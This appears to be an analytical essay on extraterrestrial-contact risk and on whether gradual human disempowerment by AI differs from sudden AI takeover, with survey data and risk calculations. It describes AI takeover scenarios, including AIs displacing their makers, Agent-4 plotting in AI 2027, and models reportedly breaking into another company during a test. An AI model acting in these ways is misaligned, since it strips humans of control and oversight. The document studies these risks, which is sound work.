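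Scientists disagreed about how much anyone could learn from this history. Khan (2010) describes several of their responses in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*. The biologist Blair Csuti defended Hawking, arguing that evolution would favour self-preservation on any planet. The physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi thought that ethical progress might accompany scientific progress. The philosopher Savulescu pointed out that aliens might be thoroughly different from humans. Jill Tarter, who directed the search for signals at the SETI Institute, said Hawking's opinion had no more authority than anyone else's.

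The comparison is weakest on disease, which caused most of the deaths. The physicist B. G. Sidharth argued that disease, not advanced weaponry, destroyed the native civilisations of the Americas, and feared alien microbes for the same reason. But Europeans and Native Americans belonged to the same species, so the same germs could infect both. Baum and colleagues accept that an alien disease could be devastating if it infected people, since nobody would have any immunity, but point out that microbes from another biosphere might be unable to live in a human body. Colonial history is better evidence of how little control a much weaker society has over what happens to it than of what the stronger society will want.

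A common reply to Hawking is that silence would come too late, because the Earth is already detectable. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, checked this by comparing messages with ordinary radio leakage. The distance at which someone could detect a signal is proportional to

√(*PG* ÷ *Bν*),

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* is how tightly the antenna focuses it, *B* is the range of frequencies the signal covers, and *ν* is its main frequency. Spreading the same power over a range 10,000 times wider cuts the distance by a factor of 100. That is why phone calls fade quickly but radar carries so far. The table gives their estimates for a listener with a square kilometre of antennas.

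| Signal | Greatest distance for detection (light years) |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones and ordinary television signals | 0.03 |
| Message from the company Lone Signal | 1.5 |
| Steady carrier wave from one television station | 50 |
| American military radar | 60,000 |
| Radar at the Arecibo observatory, narrow-band | 200,000 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so Lone Signal's messages would add almost nothing to the risk. Lone Signal paid for the research and asked Haqq-Misra and colleagues to include its transmitter, though they say the company did not influence their methods or conclusions.

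The signals are strong enough to be detected at the larger distances, but they have not yet travelled that far. A radar pulse sent in 1976 has travelled only 50 light years. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that even if the galaxy held 10,000 civilisations, an optimistic figure, the nearest would be about 2,500 light years away, which no human broadcast has reached. The reply is more convincing if it concerns signs of life instead of radio. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, so astronomers anywhere in the galaxy have had ample time to notice it. Extraterrestrials looking for living planets to take over could have found the Earth long before humans existed, but those worried about technological rivals would have learned little from the oxygen.

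A powerful narrow-band message, repeated for years, would be easier to detect than television leakage, at least in the directions it was sent. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept that such messages would raise the chance of discovery. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) treats leakage as a further danger, not an excuse for sending messages.

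Supporters of messaging extraterrestrials also have to explain how a message could be both harmless and useful. Doug Vakoch, the head of METI International, wants to test whether a deliberate signal will draw a reply, according to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020). A reply would mean that the message had changed the extraterrestrials' behaviour, possibly for the worse. This would be true even if they already knew about humanity and had been waiting for an invitation.

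Haqq-Misra and colleagues set out the value of sending a message roughly as

(chance of detection × average value of the response) + other benefits − cost.

The other benefits include public education. Nobody knows whether the average response would be good or bad, and a small change in the guesses can reverse the answer. If 90 per cent of responses were worth +1 and 10 per cent were worth −10, the average would be −0.1. With 92 and 8 per cent, it would be +0.12. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) concludes that the question is "fundamentally undecidable".

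Waiting still has an advantage over sending, because people who wait can send a message later but nobody can recall one already sent. Opponents of messaging would listen for decades or even centuries first, and some call transmission "reckless endangerment of all mankind". But if every civilisation reasons this way, they will all listen and none will hear anything. Vakoch points out that searches for deliberate signals already depend on another civilisation being willing to send them.

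A few people could send messages to extraterrestrials without everyone else's consent. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimated that transmitting to stars within 50 light years for a century would cost several million dollars, which a rich individual could afford. They found no guidelines on sending messages before anyone has detected extraterrestrials, and thought a complete ban would be impossible to enforce.

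### Why Bostrom leaves the problem to later generations

In 2002, Bostrom classed alien conquest as a whimper, assuming that humanity would already have spread between galaxies. On a single planet, the same attack could be over quickly, which would make it a bang. He thought an encounter any time soon was very unlikely and that people could do nothing about it now, so he left the problem to future generations. The low probability is a good reason to give other dangers priority. But people can already decide whether to send signals into space, and a signal sent today might bring a response that later generations could not prevent.

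Bostrom also argued that discovering life elsewhere would be bad news about humanity's future. The absence of any visible alien civilisation suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a visible galactic civilisation is extremely improbable. This obstacle, known as the Great Filter, could lie in humanity's past, for example at the origin of complex cells, or in its future, if most technological civilisations destroy themselves. Finding that complex life had evolved independently on another planet would make the early steps look easier, and so make a future filter more likely. Baum and colleagues classify the mere detection of another civilisation as a benefit because of what people would learn. This is compatible with Bostrom's view, since people may benefit from learning an unwelcome fact.

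### Whether extraterrestrials would be machines

Hawking's nomads and Diamond's conquerors are living creatures. The historian Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that most extraterrestrial intelligence, if it exists, is probably post-biological. He has three premises:

1. The oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, because stars like the Sun formed long before the Sun did.
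2. Technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. In the long run, cultural change overtakes biological evolution and produces something beyond biological intelligence.

The third premise rests on what Dick calls the Intelligence Principle, that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or endanger itself by failing to. He expects a civilisation to combine biological and machine intelligence for a period, and almost certainly to become post-biological once it has had computers for more than about 1,000 years. If it then lasts a billion years, it is biological for only a millionth of its history, so he concludes that about one civilisation in a million is biological.

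That figure depends on how long civilisations last. If they typically lasted 10,000 years, one in ten would be biological. It also depends on all of them making the change. If a tenth refused and lasted as long as the rest, at least a tenth would be biological. Dick considers moral objections to such a change but expects them to weaken. He also admits that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that can predict humanity's future, let alone another civilisation's. His argument gives good reason to think that very old extraterrestrials would be unlike humans, but weaker reason to think that nearly all of them would be machines.

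If Dick is right and extraterrestrial intelligences are machines, several of the dangers that Baum and colleagues list would change. Machines would not need to eat people and would have no diseases of their own to pass on. They could tolerate vacuum and radiation, so they might have little interest in the Earth's surface and could live far from any planet. They would also be effectively immortal, so a journey of thousands of years would be less of an obstacle. Dick thinks they could do good or evil on a far greater scale than biological beings could, and that their minds might be too different from ours for communication.

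He also expects them to be more interested in receiving signals from young civilisations than in sending any. If so, listening for signals would be less likely to succeed, and anyone who transmitted would be more likely to be heard.

Some of these machines might have replaced their makers against the makers' will. Baum and colleagues include this possibility among the unintended harms. They imagine a benevolent civilisation that loses control of an AI, which displaces its makers and then destroys humanity in pursuit of its own objective.

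### What people could do about it

Extraterrestrials could displace humanity in any of the three ways. They could deliberately cause extinction to stop humanity from expanding. They could subjugate people by keeping them for labour or amusement, leaving many alive but making the decisions themselves. Marginalisation could follow even from friendly contact. Baum and colleagues fear that people might lose confidence in their own culture on seeing how much more another civilisation knew, even if they were free to reject its help. People would still hold every office, but they might come to leave the important questions to the extraterrestrials. This could happen without anyone intending it, and Baum and colleagues suggest that considerate extraterrestrials might reveal themselves slowly to avoid it.

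People's ability to reverse the displacement would depend largely on distance. If the extraterrestrials could only send messages, people could stop listening. If they arrived in force, people would have less leverage over them than over an early-stage AI, which runs on human computers and needs human workers. People also could not have trained the extraterrestrials, tested them or refused to build them. Before contact, people can decide only how conspicuous to be, what to reveal about themselves and how well to prepare for a disease or a dangerous message.

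## Whether gradual marginalisation is a separate risk from sudden takeover

Friendly extraterrestrials might marginalise people without meaning to, and Kulveit and colleagues think obedient AIs might do the same. If gradual marginalisation is a separate risk rather than a slow form of takeover, researchers could prevent every takeover and humanity could still be marginalised.

Two risks are separate in this practical sense if each can happen without the other, and if the measures that remove one leave much of the other in place. They can still be linked. For example, diabetes makes heart disease more likely, but the two are separate illnesses with separate treatments.

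The case for separateness rests on four claims:

- Marginalisation can happen even if every AI does what its user wants.
- Aligning individual AIs does not prevent it.
- It offers no single moment at which people could resist.
- It can end with people alive and comfortable.

### Obedient AIs and honest advice

One example of people losing influence to AIs that all do what their users ask would show that marginalisation does not require a takeover. Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to hand their management to AI. The table gives one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars.

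| | Rival keeps human managers | Rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human managers | 10 | 2 |
| Firm hands over to AI | 15 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by handing management to AI, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hand it over and earn $6 million each, when they could have earned $10 million each if both had kept human managers. Every AI has done its job, but the owners have less money and less say in how their firms run.

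Ryan Greenblatt has argued that aligned AIs would at some point start working on such problems for the people they serve. An honest AI adviser could explain the trap to both owners, draft an agreement to keep human managers, and check that the rival complied. With only two firms, that might well be enough.

Cooperation gets harder when the rivals are thousands of firms or armed states. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied, without being certain, that even AI representatives who served everyone faithfully might fail to solve such problems. The disagreement is over whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at once. In an arms race, AI diplomats might find a treaty that humans had missed. They might also compete to make threats that nobody could withdraw, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a hidden disadvantage.

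The co-author also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who argue honestly for them, but other humans keep getting richer and bidding for the land, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike the monkeys, own the city at the start and write its laws. Honest advisers could help a great deal if they warned people while this was still true. They would help less if an owner heard the warning and preferred the profit, because an obedient AI would carry out that decision too.

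So obedience alone does not prevent marginalisation, but good advice might. The claim that aligning individual AIs is not enough is therefore correct if "aligned" means following instructions, but less clearly correct if it means looking after the user's long-term interests, including an interest in keeping some influence.

The remedies differ more sharply. Searching AIs for secret plots would not prevent marginalisation if the AIs were obedient and had no plots to find, and a tax on AI revenue would not have stopped Agent-4. Some conditions might reduce one risk and increase the other. The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by Kulveit and colleagues partly because he doubted that AIs would collude against people. He thought AIs in China and America were unlikely to cooperate much, and expected a lasting system of checks and balances. Such rivalry would make a joint takeover harder, but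 it would also push both countries to hand decisions to AI faster, which is the process Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Whether comfortable irrelevance is a catastrophe

Whether people end up alive and comfortable does little to distinguish the two risks. People are also comfortable for a while after the takeover in *AI 2027*, and Kulveit and colleagues think marginalisation could end in extinction. However, one could object that if people were irrelevant but comfortable, this might not be a catastrophe.

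Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human agency as existential only if it is permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential. They accept that whether a loss meets this test is partly a question of values, since it requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Nobody controls the world economy or decides how culture will change, so perhaps people have little control to lose. But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone was in control. The economy has served people because it has depended on them as workers and customers.

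This reply works best for people who become poor. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept losing influence if they stayed comfortable, but they would need a reason to expect that comfort to last once nobody depended on them.

### Whether power would pass to a few people

Most people might lose their influence to a few other people, as in the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Most of humanity would then be powerless, but no other intelligence would have displaced it.

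This is a serious objection, because the more faithfully AIs serve their users, the more likely those users are to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would put pressure on the powerful too, since an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who did not. Someone who examined 20 of 10,000 daily decisions would see only 0.2 per cent of them, and would need AIs to choose which 20.

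That answer holds as long as the powerful have rivals. A ruler without competitors would have no pressure to delegate, and could keep control for as long as the AIs stayed loyal. Marginalisation by obedient AIs is therefore most plausible where power is spread among many competing people, which is also the best protection against a coup.

### Whether it is one risk in two phases

Bales argues that a society in crisis would be easier to take over. Much the same is true of a marginalised society, because AIs that already ran the ministries and the army would have little left to seize. On this view, gradual marginalisation matters mainly because it makes a takeover easier, as it does in *AI 2027*.

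Marginalisation is more than a first phase of takeover only if people could permanently lose their influence without one. AIs that refused to give decisions back would be subjugating people, so attempts to recover control would have to fail for some other reason. A country might be unable to shut down the AIs that ran its farms and power stations because its people would starve before they relearned the work. Or each country might be willing to stop relying on AIs only if its rivals stopped first. Such obstacles are possible, but they would have to prevent recovery for ever, so permanent marginalisation without a takeover is less likely than the ease of drifting into dependence suggests.

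If AI progresses quickly, a sudden takeover could also interrupt gradual marginalisation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff are marginalised for only a few months before Agent-4 starts plotting. Christiano described a slow decline in 2019 but now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

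But a gradual process, one made of many small steps, need not take decades. The AI researcher David Dalrymple has suggested that people could permanently lose control within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold over them. He suggested that extinction would take 10 to 20 years because robots are hard to build.

Suppose that each year brings a 20 per cent chance of a successful takeover. A decline that needed ten years to become permanent would do so before any takeover in about 11 per cent of futures (0.8¹⁰), and one that needed three years would do so in 51 per cent. If safety research cut the yearly chance of takeover to 2 per cent, the ten-year decline would become permanent first in 82 per cent of futures, unless people stopped it. Preventing takeovers therefore gives a slow decline more time to become permanent. The speed of the decline affects how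 likely marginalisation is, but does not make it the same thing as a takeover.

### Whether people would resist

A slow decline would plausibly offer no single moment for resistance, since people don't revolt when a firm lets software approve its invoices. But it also gives people many chances to object, at every election, strike and contract negotiation.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they would use them. In his August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster with almost no resistance. He credits them with bringing economics, politics and culture into the subject, but considers their accounts technologically deterministic, because in them technology drives events and people mostly adjust. He prefers a metaphor from Alex Roland's work on the history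 of war, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

His criticism that the perfect storm contains only feedback that makes things worse applies to both scenarios. Feedback could also counteract the decline, for example if redundant workers went on strike and won limits on automation. Jedlička describes several social processes that could slow the decline, split it into different paths or reverse it.

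One is interpretation, because reactions to AI will depend on what people think it is doing. Even a false belief can have real consequences. A sound bank can fail because customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company lays off staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, the anger may still lead to laws against AI.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar action in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects people to defend AI,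 because many will come to depend on it for their income. He imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals", with a serious chance of violence.

Countries might also take different paths, since early choices and existing institutions limit what each can do later. In 1846 Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the decision shaped the network from then on. Choices about whether to publish AI models or how to train them could have equally lasting effects. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy to produce different results from America's looser rules. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

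Finally, people could become attached to AIs or rebel against them. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots designed to give warmth and touch, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. People who grew up with such machines might defend them. But psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, and an AI that constantly guided someone's behaviour could provoke that reaction.

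Jedlička combines these ideas in what he calls a "social singularity". The more familiar technological singularity is a hypothetical breakthrough after which AI transforms the world. A social singularity happens when people's response to an expected breakthrough becomes strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before the breakthrough and even prevent it.

Events in September 2026 give this idea some support. OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and OpenAI's chief executive told his staff he was open to it, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes politicians in Washington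 and California rushing to write new rules.

However, a hack and a warning of extinction caused this alarm. The newspaper also quotes David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who says people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy, and already delegate some decisions about whom to kill in war. This gradual transfer has not caused comparable alarm. People may respond strongly to the prospect of a takeover and still let it continue.

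### How the authors he criticises could answer

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail. They think, as Jedlička acknowledges, that AI could help security forces hold off a revolution. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario also includes riots and resistance to surveillance, so the disagreement is about whether conflict would help.

Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that protest works when someone needs the protesters. The striking screenwriters could pressure the studios in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write them, another strike would cost the studios much less. The Luddites are also a poor precedent for success, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

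But people could act before they lose their leverage. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that they force a lasting change of course. If that chance stays the same, they have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 years. If it shrinks by a fifth every year as they lose leverage, they have only a 22 per cent chance, and more time adds almost nothing. If it grows by a fifth every year as they become more alarmed, they are almost certain to succeed. Neither side has evidence about which trend would be stronger.

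Polling suggests that alarm alone is not enough. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, but 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports these figures, argues that people fear AI but keep using it. This is weak evidence against Jedlička, however, because revolts are hard to foresee.

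A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, explains why. In it, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots. The two crowds differ only in when one person would join, so a survey of their attitudes would give almost the same results for both.

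Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer the objection that countries may take different paths by pointing to competition between them. Suppose a region with 15 per cent of the world economy keeps people in charge and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rest of the world relies on AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years the region would have less than 2 per cent of the world economy. It might still govern itself, as small countries do now, but only if its far richer neighbours left it alone.

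They could also say that they described what might happen if nobody acted, in order to persuade people to act. If their warning helped bring about the response Jedlička expects, and the decline stopped, it would not have been a mistake.

Jedlička concedes that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. He also accepts that an advanced AI might predict unrest, or even cause it. He does not rule out a takeover that happens regardless of public debate, and he warns that societies' past success at correcting themselves does not guarantee that they will succeed with AI. He gives no probabilities. His critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose their influence after years of conflict.

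### Adding the risks together

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to count both risks without assuming that they are independent. They divide all futures into those with a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI and those without one. The total existential risk is then

(chance of catastrophe × chance that it proves existential) + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance that it leads to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The chance of reaching one of these outcomes through a catastrophe is then 4 per cent. If there is a further 3 per cent chance of reaching one without a catastrophe, the total is 7 per cent. Leaving out that 3 per cent means assuming that these outcomes can't happen without a catastrophe.

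The two parts of the sum cover different futures, but a change in one can affect the other. The 3 per cent comes from the 90 per cent of futures that avoid catastrophe, so the risk within those futures is about 3.3 per cent. The table changes only the chance of a catastrophe and keeps the 3.3 per cent rate and the 40 per cent figure fixed.

| Chance of catastrophe | Risk through catastrophe | Risk without one | Total |
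|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (starting figures) | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| 5%, after successful safety work | 2% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 0%, after safety work that prevents every catastrophe | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 15%, because society has come to depend on AI | 6% | 2.8% | 8.8% |

The practical reason to treat the slow route separately is that preventing every catastrophe removes only just over half of the total risk. The last row covers the objection that marginalisation is the first phase of something worse. In that row, dependence on AI adds nearly two percentage points to the total, all of it in the column for catastrophes, so measuring the danger of marginalisation only by the risk without a catastrophe would miss the increase.

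The division also differs from the one between takeover and marginalisation. An AI that took control without bloodshed and ruled people permanently would belong in the second part of the sum, while automated firms that slowly ruined the world's farmland could belong in the first. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a future with both a catastrophe and a permanent loss of agency counts in the first part even if the catastrophe did not cause the loss, so the sum cannot show what caused it.

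### How surveys merge the outcomes

Real figures for this sum would have to come from expert judgement, but the best-known expert surveys do not separate the outcomes. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For one question, researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 replies.

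AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in September 2026. The wording still combined extinction with disempowerment, but the median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

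The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts received replies from about 10 per cent of the researchers it invited, and the survey probably under-represented people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it sampled.

It is hard to tell from a median of 10 per cent which outcome researchers fear. One person might put 9 per cent on extinction and 1 per cent on survival without power, and another might reverse the figures. Both would answer 10 per cent, though the first should worry mostly about pandemics and weapons and the second about who makes decisions. The word "similarly" also means that researchers who agree on how likely comfortable irrelevance is can give different answers, because those who think it is as bad as extinction will include it and those who think it is harmless will not.

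The wording of the questions seems to have affected answers to the 2023 survey. According to IFLScience, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. On another question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, 38 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The difference may partly reflect people who fear disempowerment more than death, but the questions also differed in other ways.

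Wording has large effects elsewhere in these surveys. In the 2024 round, researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

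Later studies have reused the combined question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted it for the audience of an event at Harvard, who gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent beforehand. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the question word for word. It also gave them a list of causes. One of these, an "AI race", covers both automated wars that spiral out of control and companies that replace workers until people depend on AI, so a sudden disaster and a slow decline would receive the same label.

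Other questions avoid this problem by counting only deaths. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to Insider.gr. The table compares what each figure would include.

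| Figure | Everyone dies | People survive under an AI that holds them down | People live comfortably without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Yes | Yes, if it is permanent and severe | Only if the respondent thinks it is as bad |
| Hubinger's estimate | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's question | Yes | Only if a tenth of people die | No |

Asking about more risks does not necessarily help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks one by one. They placed the centralisation of power among the five likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. But the paper's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A country whose citizens lost all influence while growing richer would match neither example.

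The YouGov poll did separate two of the outcomes. In it, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. Some people evidently expect humanity to lose control of AI and survive. A survey could go further by asking researchers for the chance that nobody survives, the chance that people survive under AIs that prevent them from regaining power, and the chance that people survive without influence even though no AI is stopping them from regaining it. It could then ask separately how bad each outcome would be.
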